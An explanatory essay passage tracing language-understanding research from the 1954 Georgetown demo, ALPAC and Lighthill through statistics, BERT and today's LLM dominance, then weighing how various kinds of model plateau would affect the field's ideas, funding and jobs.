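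The best current models probably no longer make some of the old mistakes. In January 2023 ChatGPT classified "If p then q. q, therefore p" as a valid argument. A model that still reasoned this way could hardly write the long proofs that Lean now accepts. Winograd-style pronoun puzzles no longer separate good models from bad ones. But Saba's tests of belief puzzles predate the first reasoning models, and the 2026 experiments on "every" and addition left out the leading models, so neither shows how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would handle the puzzle about Ruth and the mayor.

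## How language-understanding research rose, lost funding and was overtaken

Researchers were trying to make computers interpret ambiguous sentences decades before the first transformer, and they have changed their methods roughly every 20 years. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, list four periods: information theory in the 1950s, formal grammar and logic in the 1970s, statistics in the 1990s, and deep neural networks in the 2010s. Sponsors withdrew much of the field's funding twice during this time, and those cuts are the closest precedents for what could follow a disappointment with language models.

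### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its designers had chosen the sentences to suit it. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machine translation could be achieved within three to five years. US agencies wanted to read Soviet science and spent about $20 million on machine translation research over the next decade.

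Grammar turned out to be easier to program than knowledge of the world. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been MIT's first full-time researcher on machine translation, gave the example "The box was in the pen." In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, the pen has to be a playpen, because the box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator needs to know this, since many languages have different words for the two. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of such facts, and nobody could supply one. Winograd schemas, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase, later tested the same kind of knowledge.

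In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, which reported in November 1966. The committee found that machine output needed so much correction that it was slower and more expensive than human translation, and it saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also found no shortage of translators. One government service had about 4,000 under contract and used around 300 in a typical month. The committee recommended funding basic research in computational linguistics and tools to help human translators.

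The agencies acted on the criticism more than on the recommendations. US government funding for machine translation almost stopped and stayed low for more than a decade. In 1968 the researchers' society dropped "Machine Translation" from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The technical failure only partly explains the cut. With thousands of translators idle, even a fairly good program would have been hard to justify, and after Dostert's prediction it would have looked like a failure. The committee also considered mainly what US agencies needed, which was translation from Russian into English. Places with more translation to do reached different conclusions about similar technology. In the late 1970s Canada began using a program to translate weather forecasts between English and French, and the European Commission bought Systran, a system that had grown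 out of the Georgetown work.

### SHRDLU and the Lighthill report

The best-known hand-written system, SHRDLU, came after ALPAC. Terry Winograd wrote it between 1968 and 1970 as a doctoral student at MIT. It took typed instructions about a simulated table holding blocks, pyramids and a box, turned each sentence into a small procedure and ran it. For "Pick up a big red block", it searched the table for something that was a block, red and big, moved anything on top of it and grasped it. It kept a record of its goals, so it could explain why it had moved a block. When someone told it to grasp "the pyramid" and there were several, it replied that it couldn't identify which one the person meant.

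SHRDLU's words were linked to objects, if only simulated ones, and Bender and Koller say a text-only model lacks such links. But Winograd had to write the links himself, and they worked only for the table. A new subject required new procedures, which could interfere with the old ones. Winograd later said that he had worked through the published conversation line by line and had never tried to make the program good enough for other people to use. Systems of this kind did best on narrow subjects. LUNAR, built at about the same time to answer questions about moon rocks, handled 78 percent of the questions geologists asked it at a 1971 conference.

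In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. In his 1973 report he saw promise in industrial automation and in using computers to study the brain, but little in the general-purpose robots and programs that were supposed to connect the two. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each step has 100,000 possible sequences of choices after five steps and 10 billion after ten, so a method that works on a toy problem, such as SHRDLU's table, can be hopeless on a real one.

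The council then cut its support, and AI research survived at only two or three British universities (accounts differ). The reasons were partly political. The leaders of Edinburgh's AI group, the largest in the country, were asking for a lot of money while quarrelling with each other, and the council wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill based his verdict mainly on his own reading of the literature, whereas ALPAC had compared quality, costs and demand.

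Politics also helped bring the money back, although nobody had yet solved the combinatorial explosion. In 1983 the British government launched the £350 million Alvey programme to support computing research, including AI. Japan had just announced an ambitious computing project, and Britain was afraid of falling behind.

Both reports were broadly right about what the programs of their day couldn't do. Many sponsors treated those limits as a ceiling, which neither report had established, and researchers got past them only with other methods.

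### Statistics and annotated text

In the late 1980s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek gave up writing rules for translation and estimated probabilities from text instead. The group used the proceedings of Canada's parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, its program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) · P(f | e)

where P(e) is the probability of e as a piece of English, and P(f | e) is the probability of f as a translation of e. The French word "avocat", for example, can mean either a lawyer or an avocado. If both readings explain the French equally well, P(e) decides between them, since English speakers often write "the lawyer objected" and almost never "the avocado objected".

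P(e) came from a language model in the same sense as today's, but the model looked at only the previous two words. It would still have failed on Bar-Hillel's sentence, because the two words before "pen" are "in the". But in subjects with plenty of text, the method worked well enough to make hand-written grammars look like wasted effort. Jelinek famously joked that his speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist.

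The field adopted statistical methods quickly. Church and Liberman recall that very few papers at ACL's conferences were statistical in 1990, and that nearly all were ten years later. They had expected the next generation to rebel by going back to rules and logic, but it turned to neural networks, which had gone out of fashion in the 1990s.

Statistical methods still depended on linguists, because programs learned to analyse grammar from sentences that people had labelled by hand. Those collections have outlasted most of the programs. Universal Dependencies marks the grammatical structure of sentences in more than a hundred languages, according to *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (Opitz, Wein and Schneider, 2024). Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) records who does what to whom. The AMR graph for "The boy wants to go" links the boy to both the wanting and the going,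 because he is the one who wants and also the one who would go, though the sentence only implies the second. AMR leaves out a lot, including tense, so "The boy wanted to go" gets the same graph. It also treats words like "every" only roughly.

AMR captures real features of meaning, and researchers have used it to improve translation, information extraction and communication with robots. But Opitz and colleagues, who argue for the value of linguistics, concede that systems combining structures like AMR with neural networks don't consistently beat neural networks alone. They see more promise in using the structures to test and interpret models.

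### BERT, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Before 2018, researchers usually built a separate system for each task. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, learned from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Anyone could then fine-tune the same model for a task with a modest number of labelled examples.

The main benchmark was GLUE, a set of nine tests that included judging whether one sentence followed from another and whether a film review was positive. When models beat its human baseline, researchers moved on to SuperGLUE, which they had designed to be harder. Scores on both are averages out of 100.

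| Test | Released | Tasks | Early score with BERT | Human baseline | First model above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 9 | 80.5 | 87.1 | June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 8 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 |

Models passed the human baseline on the first test after 14 months and on its replacement after 20. Both baselines came from crowdworkers with a little training, so a model could pass them without matching a careful expert. Models could also score well by picking up on telltale words, as BERT did on the test of arguments. Still, a single general method overtook nearly every specialised system in the field in under three years.

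Sam Bowman, who helped create both benchmarks, checked many of the submitted results himself. He told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he noticed they were increasingly "old or simple ideas scaled up". Quanta interviewed 19 current and former researchers for its oral history, *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field*. One of them, Julian Michael, remembers that people dropped many projects when BERT came out.

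### What researchers believed in 2022, and what happened next

Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and calls the experience a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show his group that GPT-3 would fail at logic questions, but had to admit he couldn't.

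Most of their colleagues were still sceptical of scaling two years later. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the wider field that includes NLU. It asked them whether they agreed with about 32 contested statements, and to estimate how many of their peers would agree. One statement was that existing techniques, given the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Respondents expected 47 percent to agree, but only 17 percent did, the largest such gap in the survey. Half thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems.

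ChatGPT came out five months later, but it didn't prove that the 17 percent who agreed with the statement were right. The statement covered every important problem, so a sceptic could have expected great progress and still rejected it. Reasoning models also depend on training methods that were not established in 2022. The gap is better evidence of how the field misjudged its own views, since people thought supporters of scaling made up half the profession, apparently because those supporters were so prominent.

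The survey's sample was also skewed. The 327 respondents were about 5 percent of those who had published enough to qualify, and 58 percent of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35 percent of ACL's members. Many had heard about the survey on Twitter, where much of the argument over language models was taking place.

The survey also asked about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs fall by at least half from their peak. Thirty percent of respondents expected one within ten years and 62 percent within 30. Michael and colleagues caution that respondents weren't necessarily predicting a technical stall. They may have thought that a few rich companies would take over the research, or that NLP would stop being separate from the rest of AI.

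By the end of 2022 the second possibility looked likely. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta that ChatGPT had made the problems many researchers were working on disappear "in a day". A week after its launch, people at one of the field's main conferences were asking whether that conference would be the last. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Nazneen Rajani's manager told her that the company had fired some of the research team and that the rest would have to work on building models. Doctoral students formed support groups. But Liam Dugan, one of the students, says nobody he knew quit, though some became cynical and dragged their feet.

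These are memories from people journalists chose to interview, and most of them work at American universities or companies. Bowman and Michael also helped run the survey, so the two sources overlap. Not everyone saw a defeat. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen wasn't worried, because she didn't think language had been solved. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India found new problems to work on, such as a mathematics question about key lime pie that puzzles most people in India even in perfect Hindi.

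### Resnik's keynote and the loss of variety

Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland told ACL's annual meeting on July 5, 2026, "We have lost scientific pluralism." In his summary, published in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he calls the situation a "success catastrophe". He thinks the field has come to favour new methods over older knowledge, language as a way to operate AI systems over language as a subject in itself, and careers in industry over contributions to knowledge. Bender (2024), then the society's president, made a related complaint in *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*.

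Publication figures support Resnik. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were the subject of almost 80 percent of papers at leading conferences at the end of the period it studied, more than five times the share in 2022. Its collection includes ICLR, a general machine learning conference, but it also gives counts for each venue. The table covers the three main NLP conferences that met in both 2022 and 2024, and divides their papers by whether the title or abstract contained any of 90 terms associated with language models.

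| Conference | With a term, 2022 | With a term, 2024 | Without one, 2022 | Without one, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 294 (28%) | 1,483 (77%) | 738 | 433 |
| EMNLP | 520 (38%) | 1,844 (81%) | 852 | 429 |
| NAACL | 217 (33%) | 588 (68%) | 435 | 271 |

The number of papers without a language-model term fell by 44 percent, so language models did more than add to the field. Some of the drop probably came from researchers who changed their tools but not their topics, since a study of grammar that uses a language model would count as a paper with a term. But topics narrowed too. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 892 ACL papers on large language models from 2017 to 2025, compared with 262 on neural machine translation, which had been one of the field's central problems.

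A single method had also dominated around 2000, when hardly anyone at ACL was publishing non-statistical work. Resnik replies that the field used to correct itself but no longer does, because the dominant methods need enormous resources and a few companies control them. Mark Liberman, who posted the summary, prefers to compare researchers to migrating herds. He and Church argue that the next fashion always starts in a group that looks marginal at the time. Resnik's disagreement with them is therefore partly about whether such groups can still exist.

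### More papers than anyone can review

The field is publishing more papers than ever. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) reports that the output of ACL's family of conferences rose from about 975 papers in 2015 to over 8,700 in 2025. The 2026 annual meeting received 12,148 submissions, according to ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026). It accepted 2,296 for the main conference and 2,163 for Findings, a second tier. Late in the process, the organisers rejected more than 100 accepted papers after finding that they cited works that don't exist.

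Most submissions go through a shared system called ACL Rolling Review. It received 10,518 papers in January 2026 and 17,087 in May, an increase of 62 percent, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026). The number of reviewers grew by 23 percent, so at three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 reviews per person to 4.8.

Reiter (2026), in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?*, suspects that much of the increase comes from people who need publications to get a degree or a job. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38 percent of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. This fits Reiter's suspicion but doesn't prove it, because those authors could be padding their CVs or could be ordinary newcomers. Since October, authors have had to provide a qualified reviewer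 for each paper or enter it in a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity, and nobody may submit more than 20 papers in one cycle.

Established researchers, meanwhile, are publishing more of their work outside ACL's venues. Jurgens followed 4,181 of them and found that the share of their papers at ACL's venues held at around 80 percent until 2020 and fell to 63 percent by 2025, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent. Most of the change came from researchers sending the same kind of work to different venues. They have a good reason to, because Jurgens estimates that a paper gets 75 to 118 percent more citations at a general conference than it would have at an ACL one. The estimate relies on matching similar papers, so it may include differences in quality that the matching missed.

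### Compute and public money

Universities have far less compute than companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey that found a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. That year industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

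Published papers point to a similar scale of equipment. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected the hardware reported in 13,921 NLP papers. Among the papers that gave enough detail, the median in 2025 was 1,248 trillion calculations per second, equal to four of Nvidia's A100 chips. Running nonstop at that theoretical maximum, this hardware would need about 2,500 years to do 10^26 calculations, a total that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. It would need almost 24,000 years to match Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

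But most research doesn't involve training a frontier model, and a lack of hardware seems to reduce a paper's influence less than one might expect. From 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84 to 90 percent of the reported computing capacity but only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and venue, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. Research on syntax and discourse, two of the older subjects, also needed less hardware than research on agents or code.

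This weakens part of Resnik's argument, since a small group can evidently still do influential work. The study's main limitation is that it covers only published papers, so it misses projects that researchers never started because they lacked the machines. Also, fewer than half of the papers reported enough detail to be included.

Studies disagree about whether the divide in computing resources is mainly between universities and companies. Chen and colleagues found that research with industry authors used more hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that computing resources correlated with national funding and citations, but not strongly with whether the work was academic or industrial. Neither study covers the largest industrial projects well, because their developers often don't disclose what hardware they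 used.

Public funding for computing in the United States has not collapsed the way support for machine translation did after 1966. The National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the agency made about 20 percent fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 percent. The number of proposals therefore rose by only about a tenth, so the success rate fell mostly because there were fewer grants.

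Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer and larger projects. In the latest year of a survey of 57 US computing departments, the 90th percentile of research spending rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the bottom quarter hardly changed. These figures cover all of computing, so they don't show what happened to language research.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science and gave applicants about six weeks before the first deadline, which favoured institutions that already had teams and administrators. The main public effort to ease the shortage of hardware is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which supported about 900 research teams and educators during its first two and a half years as a pilot. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run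 a permanent version.

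## What a plateau would change for language-understanding research

No lasting plateau in reasoning had appeared by December 2026. Pretraining loss fell that year at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The effect of a plateau on language-understanding research would depend on what stopped improving. Pretraining could stall while later training still improves models, progress could stall only on work that no program can check, everything could stall, or progress could continue without a stall. The effects on ideas and on jobs can also be opposite, as in 2022, when many researchers lost their projects because language models worked.

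### If pretraining stalls but later training still pays

OpenAI had a temporary plateau of this kind between 2023 and 2025, when its pretraining loss barely moved but its models got far better at mathematics. If pretraining stalled permanently, base models would stop learning more about words and the world from text, and developers would have to make better use of the knowledge the models already had. For each sentence a model misinterpreted, researchers would want to find out whether it lacked the necessary knowledge or had it but failed to use it. Reinforcement learning can train a model to use its knowledge, but it is a poor way to add facts.

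Languages with little written text are already close to this situation. Fortune (2026) describes one response, the Aya project at the AI company Cohere, in which 3,000 computer scientists from 119 countries built fairly small models with state-of-the-art abilities in dozens of languages that the leading models handled badly. They made up for the models' size by choosing data and training methods carefully.

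Sara Hooker, who championed Aya, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the same is true much more widely. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperforms Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters, and Aya 23 beats BLOOM with 4.5 percent as many parameters. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation, chains of thought and letting a model look things up. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach quotes Hooker's conclusion that weaker returns to compute make "our purview as computer scientists interesting again". Hooker also thinks the need for so much compute pushed universities out of the field, so a stall would let them back in.

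The comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they seem. A small new model that beats a big old one shows that methods have improved, but a big new model might be better still. Parameter count also doesn't measure training compute, because a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so small models may depend on someone else having built a larger one. Hooker also has a stake in the argument through a start-up, Adaption Labs, which has raised $50 million for models that learn on the fly. The AI100 panel's similar view of scaling isn't independent support, since Constantin lists Hooker among its members.

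*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of diminishing returns. If reducible loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, a laboratory with a hundredth of its rival's compute has 2.15 times as much reducible loss. When the rival's reducible loss is 0.20, the smaller laboratory's is 0.43. If both then multiply their compute by 1,000, their losses fall to 0.06 and 0.14, and the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.07. Gundlach and colleagues argue that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage.

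But the smaller laboratory has to find that extra compute, and most university groups would struggle to get it. If both compute budgets stayed fixed, the gap would not change. The model also assumes everyone trains on next-token prediction. Here the improvement would come from reinforcement learning, where each gain also takes many times more compute than the last.

Companies would therefore probably move their spending rather than cut it. They would hire fewer people to run larger pretraining jobs and more to write tasks and build checkers. University groups could do useful work on top of open-weight base models, which would go out of date more slowly, though this opportunity is narrower than the one Hooker describes.

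### If progress stalls only where answers cannot be checked

In this case, models would keep getting better at proofs and programs but stop improving at judging what a speaker meant. METR's November tests of research judgement hint at such a split but are too new to show a trend. Language research would matter more to developers here than in the other three cases.

The central research question would be how to tell whether one interpretation is better than another. Part of the answer might be to make more aspects of interpretation checkable. For the puzzle about Ruth and the mayor, a linguist can write both readings as logical formulas, and a program can then check whether a model has found them. The program can't tell which reading the speaker meant, but its checks could provide a reward signal for reinforcement learning. Formal semantics would then be useful for marking answers, even if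 no language model ever used a formula internally.

The rest would depend on human judgement, and the choice of judges matters a great deal. Opitz and colleagues cite a study in which professional translators ranked translation systems correctly and crowdworkers did not. Using a model as the judge has its own problems. In another study they cite, GPT-3, used to select "high quality" writing, was more likely to choose articles from US school newspapers if the school was in a wealthier area. A developer who trained a model on such judgements would be teaching it one group's idea of good English.

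Demand would rise for linguists, translators and speakers of languages that models handle badly, because poor judgement would be holding companies' products back. However, companies might offer these people short labelling contracts rather than research posts. Companies would also have much less reason to pay for work with few customers, such as documenting endangered languages, which by some predictions make up half of the world's spoken languages. Most of that work would still need public or charitable money.

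### If everything stalls

If more compute, new training methods and longer thinking all failed to raise scores on sound tests for several years at every company, this would be a serious problem for the best-known argument for scaling. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess and Go, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions overtook programs that encoded what good players know. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, hand-built knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers who supplied it, but later stopped bringing improvement and hindered further progress.

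Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" depends on computation getting steadily cheaper. He grants that if the amount available stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Researchers would be in much the same position if computation kept growing but no longer helped. A stall in pretraining alone would not put them there, because long thinking and reinforcement learning are forms of search and learning, the two general methods Sutton recommends. Pretraining on human text fits his argument awkwardly, since he ends the essay by asking for systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

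A general plateau would make slow, careful studies of language models more worthwhile. Most published experiments on how models fail describe models that developers have since replaced. If the best model of one year were still the best three years later, a study of how it handles belief or negation would still describe a model people used. Methods that look too slow today would also become more attractive, including new network designs, more efficient learning and combinations of networks with hand-written rules.

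A plateau would not remove any ability that language models already have, so the translation systems and parsers they displaced would not become competitive again. Models might also keep getting cheaper to run, which would spread them further even without improvement. Researchers would get stable models to study and some room for new ideas, but they would not regain the problems they lost to language models. Many researchers at companies would probably lose their jobs, because companies hired them to build the next model.

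### If nothing stalls

This case fits the evidence of 2026 best, and it may be the hardest one for the field. If models came to interpret any text as well as a careful expert, the engineering project of building a machine that understands language would be finished. Opitz and colleagues separate the development of language technology from a narrower kind of computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. Even if every product worked perfectly, there would still be open questions about how children learn grammar from so little speech, why languages differ in the ways they do, and how the models themselves interpret text.

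Models would probably do a growing share of that research too. They could annotate texts, draft grammars and run experiments on each other, while people chose the questions and checked the answers. Hand-built knowledge would remain in use mainly in tests and checkers, where it can be useful without covering the whole language.

The 2022 survey's organisers pointed out that a funding winter in language research could happen without a plateau, because a few rich companies might absorb the work. Continued success makes that more likely, since investors would have good reason to keep paying for models, while a public agency might reasonably ask why it should fund research on a problem that a company seems to have solved.

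### Whether a stall would vindicate symbolic methods

A plateau in language models wouldn't show that the older approach of rules, logic and knowledge bases works, though some critics would take it as proof. Symbolic systems ran into their own limits first. Even if Saba is right that neural networks handle belief and time badly, writing a formula for each reading of a sentence doesn't give a program a way to choose the right reading.

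The hybrid system in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation* (Lian and Forbus, October 2025) gives some idea of how large the remaining problem is. It builds on CNLU, a rule-based parser that turns sentences into logical statements using a knowledge base of more than 80,000 concepts and 700,000 facts. Even so, Lian and Forbus say that such rule-based systems cover too little of the language, go out of date, and need scarce skills to extend.

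The task was to read a sentence about cause and effect and list the quantities that change, with the direction of each change. For "When particles move more slowly, temperature is lower and an object feels cooler", the right answer is that speed and temperature both go down. CNLU finds this answer using dictionary entries, such as one that defines "cooler" as a "less than" comparison between two temperatures.

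In the hybrid, the parser still builds the final logical statement, but a small language model called Phi-4 helps in two ways. It rewrites each sentence in a fixed pattern that the parser can handle, so that "If the gas is cooled, the particles will move more slowly" becomes "Particles that are in cooler gas move more slowly than particles." It also helps fill gaps in the dictionary. If "closer" has no suitable entry, the system looks up "close", and if that fails, it prompts Phi-4 for an opposite, such as "farther". The entry for "farther" shows that "closer" is about distance, and Phi-4 then supplies the direction.

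The system added 28 entries from 282 practice sentences, and Lian and Forbus considered all of them reasonable. They then tested each version on 81 new sentences. Half the credit in the overall score is for finding a quantity, and half is for also getting its direction right.

| System | Quantities found (out of 100) | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Parser alone | 16.05 | 11.78 |
| Parser with new dictionary entries | 22.33 | 17.44 |
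| Parser with rewritten sentences | 26.60 | 22.62 |
| Parser with both | 34.67 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 87.88 |

With Phi-4's help, the parser scored 2.6 times as high as before, but Phi-4 alone scored 2.8 times as high as the combination. Rewriting sometimes made sentences worse, as when it turned "More people need more resources", which the parser could already read, into "People that are more in number need more resources than people."

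Lian and Forbus have reasons to continue anyway. A person can inspect a symbolic system's output, trace a mistake to one entry and correct it. Phi-4's terms often matched nothing in the knowledge base, and it once merged speed, erosion and water availability into a single quantity. The test sentences had also been on the web for years, so Phi-4 may have seen them in training. But one of the errors they count against Phi-4 is debatable. For "Convection on early Earth was faster and so plate tectonics was faster", the expected cause is the Earth's age, but Phi-4 answered "convection", which is closer to what the sentence says.

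It is unclear how accurate the parser is on the little it can interpret. The paper reports that every version got the direction right at least 90 percent of the time once it had found a quantity, but the overall scores imply only about 47 percent for the parser alone and 78 percent for the full hybrid. The higher figures may leave out cases in which the parser found a quantity but gave no direction.

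This was an early experiment on one narrow task with a small model, and a better hybrid might do much better. But even if language models stopped improving tomorrow, systems like this one would have a long way to go to catch up. The most successful combinations so far divide the work differently. Dubach notes that leading developers now connect their models to symbolic tools such as Python interpreters, and mathematicians use models together with Lean. In these combinations, symbolic methods have helped with reasoning by doing exact calculation or checking, while the language model interprets the language.

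### Whether the earlier work would have been wasted

If progress stalls, critics could also make the opposite complaint, that language researchers wasted decades on statistics and then neural networks. When Sutton wrote of "a colossal waste of researcher's time", he meant the work of people who had tried to build in human knowledge, and his evidence was that scaling had outperformed it. So critics could accuse the field of waste whether scaling fails or succeeds. Both accusations depend on whether research ended up in the best system, and a lot of useful research never does.

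Opitz and colleagues argue for that kind of work under the acronym RELIES, which stands for resources, evaluation, low-resource settings, interpretability, explanation and the study of language. They ask what the field would look like if today's models had appeared without much knowledge of linguistics. Many of the systems might be similar, they say, but researchers would have no carefully annotated collections to test them on. Researchers would also struggle to explain why a method that works for English fails for Swahili or Arapaho, and would lack the vocabulary to describe what a model gets wrong.

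A plateau would make most of this work more valuable. To find out why models had stopped improving, researchers would need tests that isolate one difficulty at a time, like the negated questions that showed BERT relied on telltale words. Individual tests stop being useful, as the Winograd schemas did, but researchers can still write new sentences in which changing one word reverses the answer. Annotated collections such as Universal Dependencies would also keep their value, whatever kind of program came next.

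Some of the work did lose its purpose. Few people will again need a system built for a single task that BERT did better in 2018, or a hand-written grammar for translating Russian. Opitz and colleagues are also defending their own discipline, with examples chosen to illustrate their case, and they don't claim that linguistics is the most important source of expertise. Their argument shows that the older research still has uses, but not that the field spent its money well, which would be much harder to establish.

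### Company investment and public grants

If models stopped improving, company investment would probably fall before public grants did. The AI100 panel calls spending on AI infrastructure unprecedented in scale and speed. According to Smith, the panel found that this spending is propping up parts of the US economy and raising fears of a financial bubble. Constantin reports the panel's finding that AI's economic effect doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or company profits. Investors who accept low returns today are presumably expecting better models later, so evidence that better models weren't coming would remove much of their reason to invest.

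Even then, a collapse isn't certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI companies' revenue is growing at historically fast rates, although so are their computing costs. It estimates that by early 2026 US consumers were getting $172 billion a year more in value from generative AI than they paid for it, up 54 percent in a year. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, so companies might be able to charge more. A company could also save a great deal of money by selling its existing models and not training new ones, at least until a competitor with an equally good model cut its prices.

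New training runs and hiring would be easiest to cut, while data centres already under construction would be harder to abandon. Because a small number of US and Chinese organisations do most frontier development, decisions at a few of them could change total investment. Investment could also fall for reasons unrelated to what models can do. For example, in November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

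Language research inside companies would have little protection from job cuts. It now belongs mostly to the teams that build models, and managers under pressure tend to keep the people whose work will reach a product soonest. A specialist in low-resource languages might keep their job if a product depends on those languages, but someone who studies how models represent tense probably would not.

Public grants usually run for several years, so they would fall later, if at all. The ALPAC report recommended basic research in computational linguistics, but the agencies cut most of the money anyway. A funder disappointed in "AI" today might be equally unwilling to distinguish between training larger models and studying meaning. If AI spending is holding up part of the economy, a crash would also reduce the tax revenue that funds grants, just as laid-off researchers were applying for them.

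Still, public agencies can support work that companies ignore. The US Office of Naval Research paid for Lian and Forbus's hybrid parser during the language-model boom, when a commercial laboratory would have had little reason to fund a system that performed so much worse than Phi-4. One grant is weak evidence of overall policy, but public funding of this kind would decide whether a stall gave other approaches a real chance. Cheap chips from failed companies would mostly help people who train neural networks, since symbolic programs run largely on ordinary processors. Symbolic programs lack people with the skills to extend them, and training such people takes years of steady funding.
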